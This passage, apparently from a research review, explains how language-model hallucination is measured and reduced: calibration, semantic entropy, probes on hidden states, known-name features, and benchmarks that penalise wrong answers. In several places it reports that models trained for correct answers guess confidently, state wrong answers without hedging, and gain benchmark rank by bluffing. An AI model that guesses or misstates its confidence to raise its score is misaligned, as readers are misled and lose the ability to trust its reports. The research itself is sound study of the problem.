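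For the same reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues have only weak evidence for their finding that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had the same Brier score as Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places.

### What later training does to calibration

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to hold conversations, follow instructions and solve problems. Base models are surprisingly well calibrated if researchers measure confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the model gives the same answer.

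In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In the bridge example, this would be 0.6. They ran more than 650 tests on models of many sizes, using trivia and math questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones were calibrated about as well as large ones.

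The researchers explain this by how base models learn. Suppose that on questions where a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of those answers would improve the model's predictions of the training text, and training should produce such an easy improvement. This works only if the network can predict how its answers will divide among meanings before it writes the first word. In support of this, models that could more easily learn to make that prediction were also better calibrated. The researchers proved only part of the argument and offer weaker results for the rest. The argument also applies only to questions similar to the training text, so it does not imply good calibration on popular misconceptions.

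The condition doesn't hold when a model works through a problem step by step, because the model can't predict its final answer before doing the work. Base models that reasoned this way about school mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right but made up a much smaller share of the 50 answers than its accuracy warranted.

Training after pretraining often makes models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the model Mistral-7B. The base version and one trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, while one trained further on people's preferences between answers was much worse.

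The same thing can happen when developers reward a model for correct answers, as they now routinely do to improve reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this reward can lead a model to put most of its probability on one answer and to guess when unsure. Suppose the base model's shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are also the true chances that the bridge opened in 1931, 1932 and 1935. A model that answers in those proportions is rewarded 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, while one that always answers 1931 is rewarded 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards ten identical answers and a semantic entropy of 0, although the chance of error is still 40%.

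Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the conflict is fundamental, because weight updates that raise accuracy can work against those that reduce calibration error. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) similarly concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration, so developers have to train for it separately.

A model can lose calibration while its uncertainty estimates still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The models in Farquhar and colleagues' main tests had all had some training after pretraining, and semantic entropy still scored 0.790. Those models predate the heavy use of rewards for correct answers, so the result may not hold for current ones.

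The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves a model's confidence estimates. Within the GPT-5 family, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found a better Brier score at standard reasoning effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141), with no further gain at high effort (0.121). Some of that improvement may come from more correct answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports that reasoning made models more accurate but made their confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

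### Long answers

If three of a report's fifty claims are wrong, a single score for the whole report is of little use, because the reader needs a score for each claim.

Repeating the whole answer doesn't directly measure uncertainty about each claim, because one version of a biography may cover the person's family and the next their career. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this problem using GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. Software split the biographies into 150 separate claims, and a language model wrote questions to which each claim would be the answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The software computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results across the claim's questions to give the claim a score. These scores identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

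A simpler method does at least as well, according to Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. The software generates several more complete answers and measures how strongly each one implies the claim. The claim's score is the average:

confidence in claim s = (1/m) × Σ P(answer j implies s), over m further answers.

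If six of ten new paragraphs about the bridge clearly imply that it opened in 1931, that claim scores about 0.6. Even a true detail gets a low score if the other paragraphs leave it out. Bouchard and colleagues found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, which often contain several claims. They also made long answers more accurate by removing low-scoring claims.

Studies like these rely on software to split the text and a judge to decide which claims are true, and both make mistakes. Amit and colleagues avoided this problem by using tasks with only one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices, so that a program could mark every item. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Confidence often failed to separate right items from wrong ones, even when it could separate right lines from wrong ones.

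They also distinguish two ways of computing AUROC for long answers. One pools the items from all answers, and the other compares only items within the same answer. A model can do well on the pooled measure by being more confident on easy tasks than on hard ones, even if its confidence doesn't show which item in a particular answer is wrong. Someone checking a single report needs to tell right items from wrong ones within that report. The failure may be less severe for facts, since a wrong date in a biography is a different sort of error from a wrong number in a matrix.

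### The cost of abstaining

The most direct way to use a confidence score is to withhold answers that score below some threshold, but this also withholds the correct answers among them. If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, withholding them all avoids about 40 errors and loses about 60 correct answers.

Yona and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many correct answers are lost when a model withholds its low-confidence answers. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, with confidence scores that resembled Nakkiran and colleagues' measurements. They then rescaled the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so any remaining loss came from the scores' limited ability to separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71). They raised the confidence threshold for answering until only 5% of all questions received a wrong answer.

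The table shows the effect on 100 questions. The percentages of correct answers lost come from the researchers' simulated data, and the other columns follow from them.

| AUROC | Correct answers lost | Correct answers left | Wrong answers left | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0% | 75 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 | 8% |
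| 0.95 | less than 5% | more than 71 | 5 | less than 7% |

With an AUROC of 0.71, the model declines 59 of the 100 questions, including 39 it would have answered correctly. About one in eight of its remaining answers is wrong, so the reader is less safe than "5%" suggests.

Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC measurements and found that most fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Besides the 0.79 for semantic entropy, their examples include a best result of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. They knew of no method that came near 0.95 on questions that depend on knowledge. The models in these examples are old, so the range may not describe the best current ones.

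AUROC alone does not determine what share of its correct answers a model loses when it reduces errors, since two scores with the same AUROC can differ in how many errors are among the most confident answers. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of correct answers kept against errors remaining. The share lost also depends on the model's initial error rate. With the same simulated scores at an AUROC of 0.71, a model that starts with 10% wrong answers would lose only about a fifth of its correct ones to get down to 5%.

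## Reading uncertainty from a model's internal activity

The methods in the previous section use only a model's answers and the probabilities of its tokens. Someone with access to the network can also examine the calculations that produce both. If those calculations contain signs of error that don't appear in the text, they might reveal mistakes that semantic entropy cannot detect because the model repeats them every time.

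### Training a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, or the model's activations, and hands it to the next layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts something from it, in this case whether an answer is right. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies to the options in multiple-choice questions:

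P(right) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b).

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state, and the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50% and a sum of 2 gives 88%. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. Collect questions and pair each with one right and one wrong answer, taking the wrong one from the model's own attempts where possible.
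2. Run the model on each question and answer, and record the hidden state at the last token in every layer.
3. For each layer, fit w and b so that the probe separates right answers from wrong ones.
4. Keep the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC on a separate set of questions.
5. Test that probe on further questions.

The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far each state lies along it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found such a direction without fitting a classifier, by averaging the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers over fifty questions. On science questions with four options, the direction gave an AUROC of 0.693 for the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B, against 0.578 for token probabilities. The paper's title has since changed to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the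 Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the revised version may no longer report this advantage.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A probe can score well without detecting anything about truth. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer than its right ones, the probe may learn to detect length and then fail on questions where length and correctness are unrelated.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) changed the labels so that answer length no longer predicted them. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers received each word equally often. They trained probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them on new TriviaQA questions and two other sets. The table compares the AUROC of these probes with that of probes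 trained on ordinary labels.

| Model | Labels | TriviaQA (familiar) | HaluEval (unfamiliar) | PopQA (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B | True/False | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | True/False | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | True/False | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

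Probes trained on the new labels did better in five of the six tests on unfamiliar questions. The labels may not explain all of the difference, because the two kinds of probe also used hidden states from different tokens.

All the probes in the table are small neural networks. The linear probes that did best on TriviaQA with the new labels scored 0.61 to 0.71 there and 0.56 to 0.70 on the unfamiliar sets. A linear probe, which reads a single direction, therefore detects much of the signal but usually not all of it. The signal seems to be more spread out for rare facts. When Bhandari and colleagues compressed Gemma's hidden states from 2,304 numbers to 64, the probe kept 85% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, but only 56% on PopQA, whose questions are about obscure subjects.

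Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models contain a signal of correctness that carries over to new data. But all three of their datasets consist of short factual questions, so the signal may not carry over to other kinds of task. Armstrong and colleagues computed one direction from science questions and another from questions about common misconceptions. In four of their five models, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so a hidden state's position along one gave little information about its position along the other.

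The science direction also failed on other tasks. On a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, it did 11 to 27 points worse than token probabilities. On trivia questions that a model answered in its own words, the researchers used the direction to choose among five attempts. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers and 46.7% if a correct attempt had been chosen whenever there was one. The researchers blame the format, since they had computed the direction from short, uniform answers.

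### How networks register a known name

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but the network may never use it. To find out, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state into a few components from a large set. Each component, called a feature, is a direction in activation space, and people can often work out what it responds to. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

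Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One unknown-name feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these directions affect refusals, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. The model sometimes declined to answer without any intervention. It declined almost every time when they added the unknown-name direction to the hidden states, and far less often when they altered the weights so that no layer could write in that direction. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist.

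The added directions were about twice as large as the hidden states, so they may have pushed the network into states that never occur in normal use. Changing the weights avoids this problem because it only takes something away. The effects were weaker in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also affected how the network looks up facts. In later layers, the parts of the attention mechanism that fetch facts about a name gave less weight to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction lowered that weight even for known names. The researchers had found the features in the base model, before Google trained it to decline questions, so that training apparently reused a signal the network already had.

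Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit, or group of connected features, is active by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, known-name features suppress this circuit and the model answers. When the question is about the unknown "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays active and the model declines. When researchers activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the "can't answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model fairly consistently replied that he plays chess.

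The circuit can also fail without any intervention. If the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the known-name features may still switch off the refusal, and the model makes up an answer. This could be why the models in Fan and colleagues' tests declined questions about invented titles but guessed about obscure real ones.

Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even for short prompts, and that a person needs several hours to understand one circuit. The account is therefore good evidence that this mechanism exists in one model, but doesn't show what share of hallucinations the mechanism causes.

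A model may also recognise a name without having the right answer. For example, it may have read a great deal about a bridge and still give the wrong opening year. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for features that predict errors when the model does answer. They read the hidden states just before the answer began, and the best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier small model, had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature activates on things that nobody has disclosed or settled, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

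These internal directions partly determine whether a model reports not knowing a name. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction on questions about known names moved the answers towards "no". Ji and colleagues (2025) likewise treat a model's expressed uncertainty as a direction in activation space. Yona and colleagues count Ji and colleagues' work among the promising ways to make a model's wording match its internal uncertainty.

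### Neurons that adjust confidence

A network can also change its confidence without changing its answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied single units, called neurons, in the last layer of several models with up to 7 billion weights. Some of these, which the paper calls entropy neurons, had large output weights but hardly affected the score of any particular token.

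Entropy neurons act through the last two steps of the model's calculation. The model first rescales the final hidden state to a standard size, then multiplies it by a large table of weights to get a score for every token. An entropy neuron adds to the hidden state in directions that barely affect the scores when multiplied by this table. But the addition makes the hidden state larger, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it. This brings the scores closer together and makes the token probabilities more even.

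Suppose the model gives 1931 a score of 4 as the bridge's opening year, 1932 a score of 2 and 1935 a score of 0. It turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, which gives about 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron halves the scores, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The most likely answer is still 1931, but the model is less confident in it.

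Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, by fixing neurons at their average values. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the model's predictions was about the same whether or not the researchers also kept the rescaling fixed. For six entropy neurons, keeping it fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

They also gave the model 100-token passages, each repeated once. Models become very confident during the second copy because they can continue it from the first. When the researchers held one entropy neuron at its average level from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to a further 70%, which shows that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but made confident errors less severe.

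Other neurons, which the researchers call token frequency neurons, shift the model's predictions towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in general text. A model tends to rely on those frequencies when it has little other information.

Both kinds of neuron help explain why token probabilities contain useful information about uncertainty. But they adjust confidence in the next token, whatever it is, and Stolfo and colleagues did not test whether the neurons respond to false statements. The effects also varied between models.

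### Flagging errors as the model writes

Probes need very little extra computation because the network already produces the hidden states. A linear probe computes one short sum for each token it checks, whereas semantic entropy requires repeated answers. Software could therefore run a probe throughout a long answer and highlight a doubtful name or date as soon as it appears. Obeso and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names and facts in long answers. Bhandari and colleagues cite the Obeso team's finding that such probes can also work on models other than the one they were trained on.

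Some probes predict whether a model will answer correctly before it starts answering. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work by Cencerrado and colleagues, who used a probe to read the hidden state right after the question. The probe predicted better than chance whether a trivia answer would be right, but it was less successful on mathematics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also trains probes on hidden states from before the answer begins.

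In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe read a model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. Among 412 attempts in which the model had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Only 45 of these attempts ended in a wrong answer, so this estimate is imprecise. A second language model, trained to make the same prediction from the visible text, did better. The hidden states did help to distinguish between two attempts at the same question, where the question's difficulty is the same for both and can't help with the prediction.

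Probes may improve as models grow. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 models and reports that the Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-weight model to 0.121 for the 14-billion-weight model. Some of that gain may not come from better probes, because the score also tends to improve when a model gets nearly all its answers right and there is less to predict.

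Nearly all the models in these studies are small and have public weights. Outsiders cannot read a closed chatbot's hidden states, so only its developer could offer flags based on them or test how well those flags work.

### Do models encode more than they state?

Some researchers think that models contain a good deal of correct information that never appears in their answers, and that better probes could extract it. The most careful case for this is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a given score ranks candidate answers:

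K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

A model has hidden knowledge if K is higher with a score computed from its hidden states than with any score computed from its outputs. The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They compared a linear probe on the hidden states with three output scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer true.

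One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's answer probabilities ranked three of the pairs correctly, and P(True) ranked five. The probe ranked all eight correctly, even though the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

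The probe beat the best output score for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated the correct answer.

The practical gain was smaller. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 attempts raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had been added to the attempts whenever it was missing, but that requires already knowing the answer.

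*Revealing economic facts* (2025) adds supporting evidence from models with up to 70 billion parameters. A linear formula fitted to the models' hidden states using only a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the models' written answers did.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues gave the probe an advantage by training it on labelled answers to about 2,000 questions of the same four types as the test questions, while the output scores had no such training. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but they tested only three. A classifier trained on the same labels, but given only the text and token probabilities, might have closed some of the gap.

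Several 2026 studies have tried to measure what hidden states add beyond information available without them:

- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. Methods that read only the output could not recover the rest.
- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to an error detector that already used the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task it rose by less than 0.005, but the detector was already close to perfect there.
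- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions from the topic and difficulty of the question. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions, and both differences were within the noise.

These results suggest that hidden states contain some extra information, but usually not much. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* also gives a reason to expect this. The network determines whether the model declines or makes something up, so its hidden states must contain that information, but they need not represent whether an answer is true, because that depends on the world.

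Servedio (2025) also objects that many earlier studies of truth in hidden states used artificial statements, so their results may not apply to text a model writes itself. Yona and colleagues point to probes that fail on new topics and to errors that models make with high internal confidence. They conclude that hidden states often lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to confess to misconduct. The training worked for deliberate violations but did not carry over to hallucinations, which would make sense if the models had no internal sign of those errors.

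Both sides could be right about different errors. In the Volvo example, the network had apparently learned the right answer, but the more familiar BMW engine dominated its output. A probe can help in such cases. But if the model learned a wrong date that many websites had copied, the network may process it the same way as a true one, in which case no probe could detect the error.

A good test would use questions that a model answers the same way every time. Researchers would train one detector on the text, token probabilities and repeated answers, and another on the same data plus the hidden states, using the same labels for both. They would then test both detectors on topics absent from the training data. If the second detector identified the consistent errors much better than the first, that would show that the hidden states contain information about truth that the outputs lack. If it did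 no better, even on large current models, the sceptics' case would be much stronger, although a better probe might still succeed.

Bhandari and colleagues' best result on unfamiliar questions was an AUROC of 0.74. This is only slightly above the AUROC at which Yona and colleagues' simulated model had to withhold about half its correct answers.

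## Training and testing models to say when they are unsure

Readers don't see the signals described in the last two sections unless software displays them or the model puts them into words. Models can write "I am not sure," but they often give wrong answers without any hedge. One explanation is that developers judge models by tests in which admitting doubt never raises the score.

### Why tests reward guessing

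Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam that encourages students to bluff. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure scores higher than the one that says "I don't know".

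The researchers first argue that pretraining leaves a model with many facts it can only guess. Some facts, such as a private person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. In a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but that would lower its score on most tests.

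Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten influential benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

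Ranking models by accuracy alone can reward guessing, as it did with two older OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Accuracy puts o4-mini first, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the researchers told both models never to decline, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead had come from guessing.

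It is harder to establish how much of today's hallucination these tests explain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Their effect would be indirect, because developers choose training data and methods partly by the test scores that result. This is plausible, but the researchers did not compare models developed under different scoring rules.

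### Penalising wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and telling the model about it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper has 2, a misprint). A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. With no penalty the same guess is worth +0.6.

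Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice, used in several national exams, but stating the penalty in each question is new. The researchers call this an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is unstated, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. Stating it lets a single model do well at any penalty by declining to answer more often as the penalty rises.

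The researchers tested how the scoring affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. With the safeguard, the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. They ran four models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each cell of the table gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, errors cost 0 | Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, errors cost 0 | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
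|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's plain accuracy, shown in the first column, so a developer who watches that number would drop it. When the scoring includes a penalty, the safeguard raises every model's score, whether or not the question states the rule. The gains in the third column are less impressive than they look, because the researchers replaced the safeguard there with one that picks the better of two answers and never declines.

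Stating the penalty helped the models without the safeguard. With a 1-point penalty for errors, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A model that declines more often under such a rule may be reacting to the rule's wording rather than its threshold, t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the two effects separately in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At t = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models decline more, but the share fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points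 without it.

The models might have failed because they could not estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon gave each model a candidate answer, a statement such as "the probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%", and the scoring rule. At 70%, a model should give the answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires.

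These are small models. The four larger models in Kalai and colleagues' test did decline to answer more often as the threshold rose, though not enough. Moon also summarises two other studies in which models were told the stakes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that large models declined more at higher thresholds but did not apply the thresholds accurately. GPT-4o, for example, declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. The paper also found evidence, in one model, that internal confidence causes the decision to decline. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) stated the penalties but left the models to work out the threshold, and the rate at which they declined barely changed. Applying a threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence gave better scores than letting the models decide.

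That last result suggests letting software outside the model decide whether to answer. Moon tried this with P(True), rescaled using questions with known answers. The software let an answer through only if the rescaled score exceeded t, so raising t could never let more answers through. At t = 0.5, this worked better than letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line. But when Moon fitted the rescaling on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the models' own decisions with that line at t = 0.75. The method depends on the confidence estimate, which may not hold up on new questions.

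### Who has adopted penalty scoring

AA-Omniscience is the most prominent test to have followed the argument. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues as their reason for penalising errors. The penalty of 1 per wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5. The instructions to the model state that declining is better than answering wrongly, but not the size of the penalty. At launch, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of the 36 models.

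Version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite ranking, included a test of recalling facts without guessing, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic uses the same kind of net score in its reports. *VB* (2026), a small test of reasoning about images, gives a quarter of a point for abstaining. Artificial Analysis's legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

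This falls short of the proposal, which was to change the scoring of mainstream tests such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Kalai and colleagues argue that separate hallucination tests can't offset the many other tests that reward guessing. Many of the other benchmarks on Artificial Analysis's list still count only right answers or completed tasks.

Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen a great deal, more because models know more than because they hold back when unsure. The table uses the launch results and later standings from Jackson and colleagues (GPT-5.5) and Jackson and colleagues (Claude Fable 5.1), all from the first edition of the test. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

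| Model | Right answers | Net score | Wrong answers | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 4.8 | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus because it had fewer gaps in its knowledge. But when it did not know the answer, it was more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong one. This may be partly because the questions it still missed were those on which it was confidently mistaken.

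Google's models changed in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put that model's share at 88%, while Gemini 4 Argon's is 4% on the current edition. The two editions use different questions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Artificial Analysis gives no cause, so the change can't be credited to penalty scoring. A low rate may also just mean that a model declines to answer more often.

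### Hedges that match the model's own uncertainty

Penalty scoring lets a model either answer or decline, and declining loses right answers along with wrong ones. Yona and colleagues want models to give the answer with a hedge instead. Their goal is faithful uncertainty, where the uncertainty expressed in the model's wording (linguistic uncertainty) matches its intrinsic uncertainty. A model should say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" when it might well give a conflicting one.

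A faithful reply from the model that dated the bridge to 1931 in six of ten attempts would be "probably 1931, but I am not sure". Answering "1931" without hedging would be correct but unfaithful. If another model gives 1932 all ten times, it can faithfully state that date without hedging, even though the date is wrong.

They think this is feasible because it requires no knowledge of the outside world. To hedge faithfully, a model only has to detect that its confidence in an answer is, for example, 0.6 and choose words to match, whereas to avoid every error it would have to determine which of its beliefs are true. The confidence and the words come from the same network, so a developer can compare them for any question, including one nobody can answer.

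Training models to express their uncertainty accurately is feasible in principle but difficult. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that leading models have typically sounded confident regardless of their intrinsic uncertainty. They describe early results from special prompts, further training and adjustments to models' internal activity as promising. They also cite findings that models which reason before answering express their confidence better, even though they hallucinate more.

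To hedge usefully, a model should also say why it is unsure. A reader who is told "It depends which bridge you mean" can clarify the question, while one who is told "I don't recall the date" can check another source. A single confidence figure can't show the reader which of these to do.

The approach does not help with errors that a model would repeat every time. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes", and the only remedy they offer is to give the model more knowledge. They still count these errors as hallucinations because the model states them with confidence, although it does so faithfully.

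### Fewer errors or a new definition?

One objection is that counting only confident errors as hallucinations lowers the count without improving any answer. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 25 of them wrong. If asked again, it would repeat 60 of the answers, 7 of which are wrong, and waver on the other 40, 18 of which are wrong.

| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given plainly | Wrong answers given with a hedge |
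|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything plainly | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Decline when wavering | 53 | 7 | 0 |
| Hedge when wavering | 75 | 7 | 18 |

Hedging leaves 25 errors under the ordinary definition, but cuts hallucinations from 25 to 7 under Yona and colleagues' definition. The objection is therefore correct about the model's output, and anyone comparing hallucination rates needs to know which definition was used.

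The hedges still help the reader decide which answers to check. A reader who can check 40 answers would find 18 errors by checking the hedged ones, but only 10 on average by checking 40 at random. The reader also gets the 22 right answers that the model would otherwise have withheld. But these benefits depend on how the reader responds to the hedges, and a reader who ignores them is misled 25 times, as before.

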